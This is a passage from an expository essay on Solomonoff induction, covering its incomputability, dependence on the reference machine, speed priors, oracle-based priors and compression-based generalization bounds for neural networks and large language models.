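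The sequence can be very simple. Laplace's rule of succession predicts from frequencies. After n bits, k of them 0, it gives a probability of (k + 1)/(n + 2) that the next bit is 0. This probability starts at 1/2, so we can append a 0. It is then 2/3, so we append a 1, which brings it back to 1/2. Repeating these steps produces 010101..., the alternating string from the first section, and Laplace's rule never gives the bit that comes next a probability above 1/2.

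Adding the successful rival to a mixture of predictors produces another computable predictor, which has its own defeating sequence, as Ebtekar and colleagues point out. The argument also covers any neural network together with its training procedure. A program for the defeating sequence need only contain the code for the network and its training, plus a short loop that picks the bit to which the network gives lower probability. The argument therefore rules out giving networks Solomonoff's guarantee in full, but it is not evidence that they predict badly in practice, because nobody expects to meet such a sequence in ordinary data.

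Any computable predictor fails on some computable sequence, built by always choosing a next bit to which the predictor assigns probability at most 1/2. Solomonoff induction avoids this only because it is incomputable. If a program could compute its predictions, the sequence built against it would have some finite complexity K, and its total loss on that sequence could not exceed K bits. But the loss would also grow by at least one bit per round, which is a contradiction.

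### Predictions that never settle for certain

M(x) is incomputable, but we can approximate it from below by running more programs for longer, as with m(x) in the first section. Predictions are harder to approximate because they are ratios. The probability that the next bit is 1 is M(x1)/M(x), where x1 means x followed by a 1. As the computation continues, the estimates of both numbers rise, so the estimate of their ratio can go up or down.

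*On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows that the predictions are computable only in the limit. A program can give a provisional answer whenever we stop it, and its answers eventually come as close as we like to the right one, but we never know whether it has run long enough.

Sterkenburg gives a simple proof that we cannot approximate the predictions from below either. If we could, we could extend a sequence with ones until the approximation showed that the predictor gives another 1 a probability above 1/2. This must happen eventually, since an endless run of ones is a computable pattern. We would then append a 0 and repeat the process. The resulting sequence is computable, but the predictor gives the next bit a probability below 1/2 infinitely often, which contradicts the finite bound on its total error.

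Small changes in the definition can make the prior harder to compute. M includes the weight of programs that print a few symbols and then run forever without printing more. Leike and Hutter show that removing these programs leaves a prior that is not computable even in the limit, at least on some reference machines.

If a program approximates Solomonoff induction's predictions and decides when to stop, the whole procedure is a computable predictor, so Putnam's argument applies to it. Two such approximations also need not come to agree as data accumulate. Neth (2022) uses this in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* to argue against the claim that the choice of reference machine stops mattering in the long run.

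### Charging programs for their running time

We could instead change the prior so that slow programs count for less. Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed such a "speed prior" in 2002. Filan and colleagues define a variant in which a program of length L that takes t steps to print x contributes 2^-L / t to the weight of x. Doubling the running time then halves the program's contribution, just as adding one bit to its length does.

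The domination argument still works, with an extra term for time. If a 200-bit program prints a sequence in t steps, the total loss on that sequence is at most 200 + log t bits. Schmidhuber's original prior is equivalent, up to a constant factor, to giving each program of length L a weight of 2^-2L / t, so program length counts twice. The table compares the loss bounds for a 200-bit program that takes n² steps to print n symbols, leaving out constants.

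| Symbols predicted | Universal prior | Filan and colleagues' speed prior | Schmidhuber's speed prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 200 bits | 220 bits | 420 bits |
| 1 million | 200 bits | 240 bits | 440 bits |
| 1 billion | 200 bits | 260 bits | 460 bits |

The bound on the total excess now grows logarithmically with the length of the data, so the average excess per symbol still goes to zero. Filan and colleagues prove the same logarithmic bound for random sources whose probabilities a program can estimate in polynomial time, meaning a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the data. For Schmidhuber's prior, they could prove it only for sequences without randomness, and they suspect it fails for random ones.

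There is no useful guarantee for slow processes. If a program needs 2^n steps to print n bits, the bound on the total loss is 200 + n bits, which is worse than the n bits lost by predicting each bit with a coin toss.

Even these priors are slow to compute. Filan and colleagues' methods take exponential time for Schmidhuber's prior and doubly exponential time for their own. Putnam's argument also shows that neither can be computed in polynomial time. A polynomial-time version would have a defeating sequence that is itself computable in polynomial time, which would contradict the loss bound, since the bound covers all such sequences. The same reasoning applies to any learner that runs in polynomial time, including ordinary network training, so no such learner can have even this weaker guarantee in full.

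Some predictors need less computation than Solomonoff induction but have narrower guarantees. Filan and colleagues describe a 1989 result by Volodya Vovk, who fixed in advance limits on a source's running time and program length, and built a polynomial-time predictor for all sources within those limits. Its guarantee doesn't cover other sources. *Learning with Simulators* (Voitovych, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) studies a learner that must label inputs from an unknown source with limited computing time. The learner's error bound depends on a time-limited version of the source's Kolmogorov complexity, and holds only if the correct labels follow a fixed rule from a suitably restricted class.

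### What a learner with limited time can extract

Cryptography shows how far ideal prediction can be from what is achievable. A pseudorandom generator is a fast program that turns a short random seed into a long output, which no polynomial-time test can reliably distinguish from coin flips. Cryptographers believe such generators exist, but nobody has proved it.

Suppose the generator takes 10,000 bits to write down and its seed takes 256. A program of about 10,256 bits can then print the output, so Solomonoff induction has a total log loss of at most about 10,256 bits on a billion bits of output. A polynomial-time predictor that isn't given the seed has a loss of close to a billion bits.

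Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, build a measure of information around this difference. They choose, from all programs that can assign probabilities to the data within a time limit, the one that minimizes the sum of its length and its expected log loss. They call the program's length epiplexity, the amount of structure that a learner with that much time can extract. The program's expected log loss is the time-bounded entropy, the amount of information that looks random to such a learner. For pseudorandom output, they prove that the entropy is nearly as large as it could be and the epiplexity is close to a small constant.

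These definitions describe an optimum, with no proof that training a network reaches it. To estimate epiplexity, Finzi and colleagues train networks and measure the area between the loss curve and the final loss. This area is the learner's total excess log loss relative to its final model, the same kind of quantity that K bounds in Solomonoff's theorem. They use it to estimate the final model's description length. They acknowledge that this is a heuristic, and they also use a slower method that produces an explicit code for the model. The two methods mostly rank datasets similarly.

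Finzi and colleagues trained language-model networks to predict elementary cellular automata, which are rows of cells that are each on or off. At every step, a fixed rule sets each cell according to its own state and those of its two neighbours. Eight bits specify any of the 256 possible rules, so the universal prior's bound on total prediction error is nearly the same for all of them. The networks had to predict a row of 64 cells after 48 steps. They quickly learned to do this almost perfectly for rule 15, which produces periodic patterns, but made no progress on rule 30. On rule 54, their loss kept falling slowly as they learned more of the structure. The length of the generating program was therefore a poor guide to how hard the data were for these networks to learn.

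The order of the data also mattered. Under Solomonoff induction, describing two things takes the same total number of bits in either order, up to small terms. Finzi and colleagues trained networks on chess games written with either the moves first or the final position first. Games with the final position first were harder to predict and had higher epiplexity. After further training on new tasks, networks trained on those games did about as well as the others on chess puzzles and clearly better at judging who was ahead. Finzi and colleagues caution that high epiplexity doesn't guarantee success on any particular new task, since the structure a network has learned may be irrelevant to it.

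Finzi and colleagues also found that a time limit can make a longer program the better choice. A short program can predict rule 54 exactly by applying the rule repeatedly, but this takes many steps. They compared networks that predicted the final row directly with networks that generated the intermediate rows first. At low computing budgets the direct networks did better, and their estimated epiplexity rose with the budget, which fits their learning more and more shortcuts for how patterns move and collide. Above a certain budget, the step-by-step networks suddenly did better and the estimated epiplexity dropped sharply, probably because they had learned the short exact method. So even a learner that makes the best possible use of its computing time may learn a longer program than the one that generated the data, and a forecast based on the shortest program can be wrong about what it has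 learned.

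## Why favour short programs, and short in which language?

Solomonoff's loss bound depends on K, and K depends on the reference machine. This bothered Solomonoff for a long time. Sterkenburg (2018), in *Universal Prediction*, quotes Solomonoff's recollection that it seemed "a serious flaw in the concept" and that he looked for an objectively right machine. He eventually gave up and came to treat the choice of machine as a way of building in what the learner already knows.

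### What a change of machine can do

The usual defence is the invariance theorem, by which switching machines changes K by at most the length of an interpreter that runs one machine's programs on the other. A similar limit holds for predictions. Suppose an interpreter that runs machine V's programs on machine U takes c bits. Random coin flips fed to U produce the interpreter with probability 2^-c, so U's prior gives every output at least 2^-c times the probability that V's prior gives it. U's prior therefore incurs at most c bits more total log loss than V's, however long the data are.

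If we fix the two machines and then collect more and more data, c stays the same and the difference per symbol shrinks towards zero. But a network's training set is fixed data, and Sterkenburg points out in his 2026 chapter that if we choose the machines after fixing the data, the difference can be any number.

One can easily build a machine that exploits this. The odd function from the addition example gives the right sum on the 992 training problems and 0 on all others. On an ordinary machine it takes about 18,200 bits, nearly all to list the training problems. A rigged machine can have this function built in. If the first bit of a program is 1, it prints the function's table and stops. If the first bit is 0, it runs the ordinary machine on the remaining bits. The rigged machine is universal, because it can run every ordinary program with one extra bit at the front.

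| | Ordinary machine | Rigged machine |
|---|---|---|
| Length of addition program | 300 bits | 301 bits |
| Length of odd function's program | 18,200 bits | 1 bit |
| Favoured after 992 examples | Addition, by 2^17,900 | Odd function, by 2^300 |

Nobody would choose the rigged machine by accident. An interpreter for it that runs on the ordinary machine has to contain the odd function, which makes the interpreter about 18,200 bits long, and whoever wrote it must already have seen the training problems.

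A much less eccentric machine, not designed to mislead, can still favour a program that is wrong about inputs unlike the training data. Suppose that every training problem is an addition with a sum below 256. The add instruction of an 8-bit processor keeps only the last eight binary digits of a result, so it gives 44 for 200 + 100. On that processor a single instruction fits all the training problems, while adding larger numbers correctly takes several. The shortest program that fits the data therefore gets sums of 256 or more wrong.

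### Universal priors that make an agent misbehave

*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) examines how a bad machine affects AIXI, a theoretical agent that has a universal prior over environments and always takes the action with the highest expected future reward. The paper relies on the fact that mixing a universal prior with any other computable distribution gives another universal prior, as long as the original keeps some weight. So a universal prior can put 99.9% of its weight on one arbitrary environment.

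Their "dogmatic" prior can be built around any computable policy, such as doing nothing. It puts a large weight on an environment that behaves like the ordinary mixture of environments while the agent follows the policy, but never gives any reward once the agent departs from it. As long as the agent complies, this environment and the ordinary mixture predict the same observations, so no observation can shift weight from one to the other. The agent departs from the policy only if the expected reward from following it drops below a threshold, which the designer can set as low as they like. In one example, the agent is rewarded for each bit it predicts correctly, and the policy gets only every third bit right. AIXI then also gets a third of the bits right, fewer than it would get on average by guessing at random.

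A second construction, the "indifference" prior, applies to an agent with a fixed lifetime of m steps. The machine reads m coin flips and uses them to scramble the agent's actions before they reach the environment. Whatever the agent does, the environment receives random actions, so every policy has the same expected reward.

Plain prediction is safer, because the learner sees the right answer whatever it predicted. For a deterministic sequence, changing the machine changes the bound on the number of wrong predictions only by a constant. But a mechanism similar to the one behind the dogmatic prior operates when a learner's data come from a fixed source. If two functions agree on every input from that source, no amount of data from it changes the relative weights the prior gave them.

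Some dogmatic priors would remain even if we required that a machine and an ordinary machine each have a short interpreter for the other. Leike and Hutter calculate that running the ordinary machine on the dogmatic one takes about 10 extra bits if the threshold is one in a thousand. An interpreter for the dogmatic machine on the ordinary one has to contain the policy, but a policy such as "do nothing" is short. The requirement also assumes that we already know which machines are ordinary, which was the original question.

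In 2010, Markus Müller tried to avoid having to choose a starting machine. He imagined universal machines emulating one another at random, with short interpreters more likely than long ones, and looked for the share of time the process would spend on each machine in the long run. No stable shares exist, and he concluded that "there is no way to get completely rid of machine-dependence".

### Do the machines agree in the end?

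Suppose a learner has seen ten zeros. In Python, a program that prints 0 forever is shorter than one that prints ten zeros and then ones. In a language with a basic instruction for "ten zeros, then ones", the second program could be shorter. Neth calls machines that use such languages "gruesome", after the philosopher Nelson Goodman's made-up colour "grue". Something is grue if it is green and already observed, or blue and not yet observed, so all emeralds seen so far are both green and grue.

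Defenders of Solomonoff induction reply that the choice of machine stops mattering as data accumulate. Any two universal priors dominate each other, so once we normalize them, a 1962 theorem by David Blackwell and Lester Dubins applies. By this theorem, each prior assigns probability 1 to their predictions converging.

But Sterkenburg proves in his thesis that for every universal machine there is a second machine, and a sequence on which the predictions of the two never converge. By contrast, the older rules in Carnap's family, which includes Laplace's rule of succession, come to agree with one another on every sequence. Convergence in the limit also gives no reason to expect a zero after ten zeros.

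Neth grants the reply for the sake of argument and asks whether it helps anyone who can only use computable predictors. By Putnam's argument, every computable predictor gives probability zero to some computable sequence. Another computable predictor may give that sequence positive probability, and then the convergence theorem does not apply. Neth cites a 2018 result by Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart that the second predictor must then give positive probability to the two moving towards maximal disagreement as they receive the same evidence.

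A toy case adapted from Neth's paper shows how this happens. One predictor always gives 0 and 1 equal probability. The other gives half its weight to "always 0" and half to tosses of a fair coin. If the first ten digits are all zeros, the second predictor gives another zero a probability above 99.9%, while the first still gives it 50%.

Defenders therefore face a dilemma: they can answer the worry about machines by appealing to convergence, or the worry about computability by appealing to approximations, but they can't rely on both answers together because the approximations need not converge. They could accept only approximations that agree about which sequences have probability zero. But these would all exclude the same computable patterns in advance, and the universal prior was supposed to exclude none. A referee suggested to Neth that the approximations could just be tools for estimating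 the incomputable probabilities that a person really holds. Neth doubts that a physical agent can hold such probabilities.

The dilemma removes a guarantee, but it is no reason to expect disagreement on ordinary data. Ebtekar and colleagues describe an approximation that runs all programs in parallel and gives a 2^-n share of the computing time to programs that begin with any given n bits. It is competitive with every short, fast program, with a slowdown that grows exponentially with the program's length. Two such approximations on different machines would both learn to predict an endless run of zeros. Disagreement is a more serious problem for hypotheses that the data never distinguish, where even the incomputable priors may disagree.

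### Domination without simplicity

The proof of the loss bound uses only the weight that the universal prior gives the true process. If any prior gives that process a weight of at least w, the prior's excess loss is at most −log w bits. Program length appears in the bound only because the universal prior uses the weight 2^-K, and any other positive weights would give the same kind of guarantee. For example, we could list all programs in an arbitrary order and give the i-th program a weight of 1/(i(i + 1)), so that the weights add up to 1. If the right program is the millionth on the list, the excess loss is at most about 40 bits, however long the program is.

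Sterkenburg concludes that domination explains the good predictions and that it is unclear what Occam's razor adds. He supports this with a theorem that, under mild technical conditions, feeding biased coin flips to all the universal machines produces exactly the same set of priors as feeding them fair ones. If a coin shows 1 nine times out of ten, a program of a hundred 1s has a weight of about one in 38,000, while a program of ten 0s has a weight of one in ten billion. The longer program has far more weight, yet the resulting prior is also the fair-coin prior of some other machine.

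The thesis applies the same theorem to a popular argument for Occam's razor. The argument is that Solomonoff's predictors prefer simple sequences and provably converge to the truth, so a preference for simplicity leads to the truth. By the theorem, these predictors are also the mixtures over everything a machine can generate from random input. Sterkenburg concludes that "we got out what we put in, after all," because both the predictors and the proof that they converge rest on the assumption that the data have such a source.

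Some preference for short programs is unavoidable, though. If the weights add up to at most 1, at most a thousand programs can have a weight of one in a thousand or more. Since there are infinitely many programs, nearly all the long ones must have tiny weights. The same is true of programs far enough down the list in arbitrary order. But this limit does not determine which programs get the large weights, and on the rigged machine a program for the odd function gets one.

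### What counts as an approximation

Solomonoff hoped his prior could serve as a "gold standard" for methods that people can run. But Sterkenburg points out that every computable method approximates the prior on some machine, so the standard rules out none of them until we choose a machine.

A universal machine can be built around any method. If a program starts with 1, the machine runs the method. If it starts with a million 0s, the machine runs an ordinary universal machine on whatever follows, so it is universal too. All other programs do nothing. A common way to approximate Solomonoff induction is to ignore programs above a certain length. If we ignore everything longer than a million bits, only the chosen method remains. That method could be a network that stores its training data and returns 0 for every other input.

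Machine learning could therefore have been correctly described as progress towards Solomonoff's ideal whatever methods researchers had developed. Sterkenburg finds the ideal just as weak as advice. It doesn't specify which machine to use, or give any way to tell which of two approximations will do better soon. It suggests little more than considering as many hypotheses as possible, and he asks, "did we need all this math for that?" He would rather have researchers find out what bias a method has and what data it suits. He considers the simplicity bias that Mingard and colleagues measured in small networks interesting in itself, but doesn't think the comparison with Solomonoff makes it any clearer.

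This criticism is strongest against claims that leave the machine unspecified. Suppose someone names an ordinary programming language before examining a network, and states how closely the network's biases should follow program lengths in that language. That rules out the rigged machines, and the claim could turn out to be false.

### Why past success cannot settle it

Functions we ordinarily judge simple have predicted well in the past, which is an obvious reason to choose a language in which they have short programs. Ebtekar and colleagues show, with a result they call meta-no-free-lunch, that this record cannot be the ultimate justification for the choice.

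Suppose we face a series of learning problems, and the answer to each is one of the 16 functions from four possible inputs to 0 or 1. The first hundred answers were all constant functions. If we number the 16 functions, the whole series is itself a function from problem number to answer number, so the basic no-free-lunch count applies to it. Among all the series that begin with these hundred answers, each of the 16 functions comes next equally often. To expect another constant function, we need a bias about series of problems, and the hundred past problems cannot supply it. The same holds for biases that humans have inherited through evolution.

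This affects Micah Goldblum and colleagues, who argued in 2024 that learning works because real data and neural networks share a preference for low complexity. Ebtekar and colleagues do not dispute the observation, but ask "low complexity relative to what, and why". It also affects Sterkenburg's advice, since we have to generalize from earlier data to judge what data a bias suits. He could accept that, because on the view he defends, inductive assumptions have no absolute justification and a method is justified only relative to them. Ebtekar and colleagues want a stronger justification, a proof that no alternative starting point open to us would do much better than the one we choose.

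### Programs with access to what the learner has

Building on work by the philosopher Gerhard Schurz, they propose favouring what is accessible rather than what is simple in some absolute sense. They measure how inaccessible a piece of information is by the length of the shortest pointer to it. A pointer to *Hamlet* could be the full text, a compressed file for a reader who can unpack it, a one-line download command for a reader with an internet connection, or the words "Text of Hamlet" for someone who knows the play by heart. The shortest pointer's length depends on what the reader already has, which they call the reader's information vantage point.

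They illustrate this with an AI program that acts through a Bash shell, a common command-line interface. Its vantage point consists of the shell and the connected disks and networks. A short command can call an installed library or download a trained language model, but no short command produces a stranger's private files or next year's share prices. Someone typing at random has a reasonable chance of entering any given short command, so the methods available to the program are those with short commands. A short command can also fetch an interpreter for another language, which makes the shell's own language less important.

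More background does not always help. Jorge Luis Borges imagined a Library of Babel that contains every possible book of 410 pages. Directions to any one book would be as long as the book, so having access to the library would not make the book easier to specify.

In the formal version, the reference machine gets a second tape, q, called an oracle, which holds the background information and which programs can read. Oracle Solomonoff induction predicts with M^q, where M^q(x) is the probability that a program whose bits are chosen by fair coin flips, with access to q, produces output beginning with x.

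The regret bound mentioned in the previous section follows in three steps. Let p be the code of a rival predictor.

1. With p on the tape, a short fixed instruction can run the rival and use the remaining coin flips as its random bits. So M^p gives the data at least a fixed fraction of the probability that the rival gives them.
2. Adding q to the tape costs at most a constant, because another short instruction can ignore it. So the rival's loss is at least the loss of a learner with both p and q, minus a constant.
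3. The regret of M^q against the rival is therefore at most the loss with q alone minus the loss with both p and q, plus a constant.

The difference in the third step is how many bits the learner would save on these data if it were given the rival's code. Ebtekar and colleagues call this the algorithmic mutual information between the code and the data. The constants depend only on the base machine.

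In the addition example, suppose the learner's disk has an addition routine that the learner can locate with a 20-bit pointer. Reading a rival's 300-bit addition program then saves at most about 20 bits, because the learner could have used its own routine. Addition also becomes shorter than memorizing after two examples instead of 21.

A further theorem shows that if a program of r bits writes the rival's code using the background information and random bits, the expected mutual information between that code and any given data is at most about r bits. An engineer therefore cannot use a short procedure to produce a much better predictor from what is already accessible. She would need new information about the data.

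The regret bound holds for log loss but fails when we count mistakes. Suppose M^q has to commit to 0 or 1 each time. Putnam's construction then gives a sequence on which M^q is always wrong, while either "always 0" or "always 1" is right at least half the time. Neither of these two predictors has appreciable information about the data in its code, so the better one's large advantage violates the bound.

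### Does the background fix the language?

The oracle version partly answers the charge of emptiness. The contents of a learner's disks are a fact about its situation, so we cannot redefine the machine afterwards to excuse a bad method. If the addition routine is on the disk, a network that memorizes 992 sums and fails on the rest has a far larger loss on new problems than a rival that uses a 20-bit pointer to the routine. The network is therefore a bad approximation by this standard, even though it would be a perfect one on a machine built around it.

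It also changes the claim that needs defending. Ebtekar and colleagues argue that no realistic alternative will predict substantially better than M^q, not that the world is simple or even that M^q will predict accurately. Their proof still depends on domination, as Sterkenburg observed of the original proof.

The method of Ebtekar and colleagues still depends on a choice of machine, though in another form. They acknowledge that building a finite background into the machine turns their method back into ordinary Solomonoff induction on a different machine. They suggest that people agree on a minimal base machine and store interpreters for other languages in q, but these interpreters cannot all have the shortest address. If the address of an ordinary language is 20 bits longer than that of a gruesome one, a hypothesis in the ordinary language starts with about a millionth of the prior probability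 of an equally short hypothesis in the gruesome one. A long run of data will overcome this difference only if the two hypotheses make different predictions about that data.

A learner can also treat past data as part of the sequence it is predicting, or start afresh with the data on the background tape. If the data is a run of zeros, the probability the learner gives to a 1 shrinks towards zero with the length of the run under the first approach, but stays above a fixed positive number under the second. The first approach is better for minimizing total loss, while the second allows a separate regret bound for each new task.

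Sterkenburg's objection from computability still applies. An oracle does not make Solomonoff induction computable, and he notes that Putnam's argument can be repeated with oracles at every level. Ebtekar and colleagues present M^q as an optimum for unlimited computing power, not as an algorithm, so its guarantee does not apply to anything that runs on a real computer.

### From the bound to a particular network

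In the regret theorem, a trained network is the rival to M^q. The theorem limits how much better than M^q the network can do, but not how much worse, so it is consistent with a network that does no better than chance on new data.

To forecast a network's behaviour, we must also assume that its predictions are close to those of M^q for some particular q. Ebtekar and colleagues suggest that q might contain common computing operations for an untrained network, and the training data or the learned weights for a pretrained one. These choices give different priors, which can lead to different forecasts.

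In the example of sums below 256, the forecast depends on the choice of q. If q contains a standard arithmetic library, the forecast for 200 + 100 is 300. If it contains only the instructions of an 8-bit processor, the forecast may be 44. Both forecasts come from the same theory and the same training data, so we cannot use the theory to determine which operations are simple for a given network and have to study the network itself.

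## Does a preference for short descriptions prevent overfitting?

A network that has a short description and fits enough training data will also do well on new data from the same source. The proof takes a few lines and assumes only that the training examples are independent draws from the source, so the network doesn't need to resemble M^q.

### Dividing up the risk of bad luck

Suppose a function h is fixed before anyone sees the data. Its training error is the share of the n training examples it gets wrong, and its test error is the share of fresh examples it would get wrong in the long run. A bad function can have a low training error by luck, but Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, limits how likely this is. The chance that the test error exceeds the training error by more than ε is at most e^(−2nε²). With 1,000 examples, the chance of a gap above 0.1 is at most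 about two in a billion.

Training picks its function after seeing the data, so we need a limit that holds for every function at once. Suppose we accept a total chance δ that some function misleads us. We can give each function h a share of that risk equal to δ × 2^-K(h). The shares add up to at most δ because the weights 2^-K(h) add up to at most 1. Setting e^(−2nε²) equal to a function's share and solving for ε gives the gap we must allow for that function. So with probability at least 1 − δ, every function h satisfies

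test error ≤ training error + √((K(h) ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

This is often called an Occam bound. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) uses it to argue that decades-old theory explains how neural networks generalize.

The proof does not assume that nature is simple, since δ concerns only the draw of the examples. If the right answers follow no short rule, no function with a short description will fit them, so the training error stays high, but the bound still holds. Ebtekar and colleagues say that we can provably prevent overfitting or underfitting (doing badly even on the training data), but apparently not both.

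The proof also doesn't need K itself, which can't be computed. It needs only weights that add up to at most 1, and any self-delimiting file format provides them if a file of L bits gets weight 2^-L. We can therefore compress the trained network with any such format and use the file size in bits in place of K, and the bound still holds, though poor compression makes it weaker.

The bound holds only if we fix the file format before drawing the data. The rigged machine from the previous section has a one-bit program for the odd function, which adds correctly on the 992 training problems and returns 0 everywhere else. With δ at 1%, the formula would limit the error on new problems to about 5%, yet the function gets nearly all of them wrong. The bound doesn't apply here because the machine's designer had already seen the training problems. On the ordinary machine, the same function takes 18,200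 bits and the formula allows a gap of up to 2.5, which rules out nothing, because an error rate can't exceed 1.

Ebtekar and colleagues make a similar point with the cubic that fits three observations on the numbers 0 to 18. They construct a set of 361 functions that includes this cubic, which is the same size as the set of straight lines. Restricting a learner to either set protects equally well against overfitting, provided the set is chosen in advance.

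The bound depends on the number of bits per training example. Suppose a network compresses to one million bits, or 125 kilobytes. With 50 million training examples, the allowed gap is about 0.08, so a training error of 2% guarantees a test error of roughly 10% or less. With 60,000 examples, the gap is 2.4 and the bound is useless. To get the same guarantee from 60,000 examples, the network would have to compress to about 1,200 bits, or 150 bytes.

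The guarantee is tighter for a function that makes no training errors. If such a function is wrong on a share ε of inputs, it gets n examples right with probability (1 − ε)^n, which shrinks quickly as n grows. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) states that a rule of k bits needs on the order of k/ε examples to guarantee an error of at most ε. The 300-bit addition program fitted all 992 problems, so the bound on its error on new ones is about 19%, compared with 33% from the general formula. Its true error is zero, so even the tighter bound can be far too high.

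### The random-label test

Zhang and colleagues used their experiment with random labels to derive a test for theories of generalization. If a measure has the same value for a network trained on real labels and one trained on random labels, it can't explain why only the first generalizes. Measures of how many functions a network can represent fail this test because they don't depend on which function it has learned.

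Wilson points out that description length can distinguish networks fitted to random labels from networks trained on real ones. A random choice among ten labels takes 3.3 bits to record, so random labels for CIFAR-10's 50,000 training pictures take about 166,000 bits, and a network that fits them almost certainly can't be described in many fewer. At 3.3 bits per example, the bound allows a gap of 1.07 between training and test error, however many examples there are. Error rates can't differ by more than 1, so the bound guarantees nothing. A network trained on real labels can have a much shorter description. Wilson cites a 2022 result by Sanae Lotfi and colleagues that guarantees an error of at most 16.6% on CIFAR-10, with 95% confidence, for a network with millions of weights.

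Wilson argues that a soft preference among functions can replace a hard limit on which ones a learner can represent. His main example is a polynomial with many powers of x, where the penalty on each coefficient grows with the power. It fits a line to points that lie on one, because the higher powers would increase the penalty without improving the fit, but it uses the higher powers to fit pure noise. Wilson compared a second-degree polynomial, a fifteenth-degree one, and a fifteenth-degree one with this penalty on three problems. The penalized polynomial did as well as the others or better at every size of training set.

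The 2006 textbook that Belrose and Pope quoted on overfitting also reports that polynomials of intermediate degree explain data best. Wilson attributes this result to a prior that treats all powers of the variable alike. The uniform prior over addition tables had a similar fault, since it gave every table the same probability.

Ebtekar and colleagues reply that a soft preference over a very flexible set of functions rules out underfitting, but prevents overfitting only if the preference suits the problem. This is compatible with the Occam bound, which limits the error on new data for a network that has been found to fit the training data and compress well. The bound doesn't guarantee in advance that training will find such a network.

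### How far the bounds reach for language models

Researchers first computed useful bounds of this kind for image classifiers. According to *Bound to Disagree* (2026), Lotfi and colleagues introduced the universal prior into these bounds in 2022, using the size of a compressed network in place of Kolmogorov complexity. The same group published the first meaningful bounds for language models in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (2023). They restricted training to weight changes that a short list of numbers could specify, so they had to store only that list.

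Those bounds counted each document as one example. Because language models have hundreds of times more weights than training documents, they had to be compressed so severely that they wrote poor text. *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (2024) instead counted each token, a word or piece of a word, as an example. With so many more examples, much milder compression was enough, and the bounds extended to LLaMA2-70B, which has 70 billion weights. However, the new guarantee is narrower. It covers the prediction of the next token after passages like those in the training text, but does not directly cover whole documents that the model writes.

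In *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025) tightened the token-level bound by accounting for how much the loss varies from token to token. They considered models trained on about 20 tokens per weight, which is roughly the best ratio for a fixed amount of computing. In their worked example, each weight is rounded to three bits and the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens. The training loss is about 2.9 bits per token and the bound adds 2.6, guaranteeing a loss of at most 5.5 bits. Guessing at random would give a loss of 15.6 bits. They also evaluated the bound on the Pythia family of open models, using four bits per weight, and found that it improved as the models grew.

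Rounding the weights still produces a file whose size is proportional to the number of weights, however little the model has learned. Qiu, Finzi and colleagues (2026), in *Requential Coding*, avoid this by storing instructions for retraining the network:

1. The sender has the network to be stored, called the student, and a stronger teacher. The receiver has an identical copy of the untrained student and the same random seed.
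2. At each step, the student generates a numbered series of candidate training batches from its own predictions.
3. The teacher accepts one, by a rule that makes the accepted batches look like the teacher's own output. The sender records only its number.
4. The receiver regenerates that batch from its number, and both copies of the student train on it.

When the student's predictions are already close to the teacher's, one of the first candidates is good enough, and its number is short. The file's length therefore grows with how much the teacher has to correct the student, regardless of the number of weights. Qiu and colleagues compress models trained on 20 tokens per weight to roughly one bit per weight. With a vocabulary of 50,000, this reduces the largest term in the bound to about 0.5 bits per token, from about 2.2 at four bits per weight.

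The resulting bounds are the best so far for models with billions of weights, and they tighten as models grow. Larger models had shorter files than smaller ones with the same loss. The method also predicts overfitting when a model is trained on the same text repeatedly. On a training set of 100 million tokens, further passes kept lowering the training loss, but the file grew fast enough to outweigh the gain, so the bound was tightest after about one pass.

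The guarantee applies to the student, which only approximates a model trained in the ordinary way. The file also contains everything the student was taught, including what it later forgot, so the shortest description may be shorter than the file.

*Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) extends the bounds beyond ordinary training on text to models that learn from their own attempts at problems with checkable answers. These models' training data depend on what the model does, which breaks the assumption of independent draws.

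A developer who only wants to know how well a model works can more easily test it on held-out data. The test concerns one fixed function, so no risk has to be divided among functions and K drops out of the formula. With 10,000 test examples, the allowed gap is about 0.015 at 99% confidence. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) compares the two approaches on adaptors, small trained additions to a language model. With equal held-out error, an adaptor of a thousand bits and one of a million bits get the same guarantee from a held-out test, so the test can certify a model but doesn't explain why it works. Compression bounds are looser, but they connect success on new data to a measurable property of the network.

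### Why do trained networks compress?

The bounds take a network's compressibility as given. Finzi and colleagues acknowledge that their argument from the training curve "falls short of explaining why the complexity is low". Wilson calls it an open question why larger networks seem to have a stronger bias towards compressible solutions. Part of this apparent difference between larger and smaller networks may come from the compressor. Qiu and colleagues note that decompressing a larger model's file uses more computation, and that using more computation on a smaller model might shrink its file too.

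Description length is closely related to how quickly a network learns, so the area between the loss curve and the final loss could serve as an estimate of epiplexity. In *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) study nearly the same quantity, called regret, which is how much worse the network predicts each block of training labels, after training only on the earlier blocks, than its final version does. They prove that for networks that fit their training data almost perfectly, the expected regret is an upper limit on the description length of the trained weights, measured with a code suited to the training method. On CIFAR-10 and its 100-class counterpart CIFAR-100, the correlation between regret and the gap between training and test performance was above 0.9.

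So a network that predicts new labels well after seeing few examples must have a short description in this sense. But this doesn't explain why ordinary training learns so much from so few examples. That explanation has to come from the parameter-function map or the training procedure.

### Fitting labels that are wrong

In the cases so far, the short rule has fitted the data exactly. But real labels contain mistakes, and many networks are trained until they fit the mistakes too. *Interpolation Learning With Minimum Description Length* (Manoj and Srebro, 2023) analyzes a learner that always chooses the shortest program that fits every training label.

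Suppose we have 10,000 training examples, a short rule gives the correct labels, and a random 10% of the labels have been flipped. One program that fits every training label contains the rule and a list of the 1,000 exceptions. If each input takes 100 bits to write down, the list takes 100,000 bits. On new inputs, the program follows the rule. If 10% of the new labels are also flipped at random, it disagrees with about 10% of them, which is the lowest error rate any program can expect.

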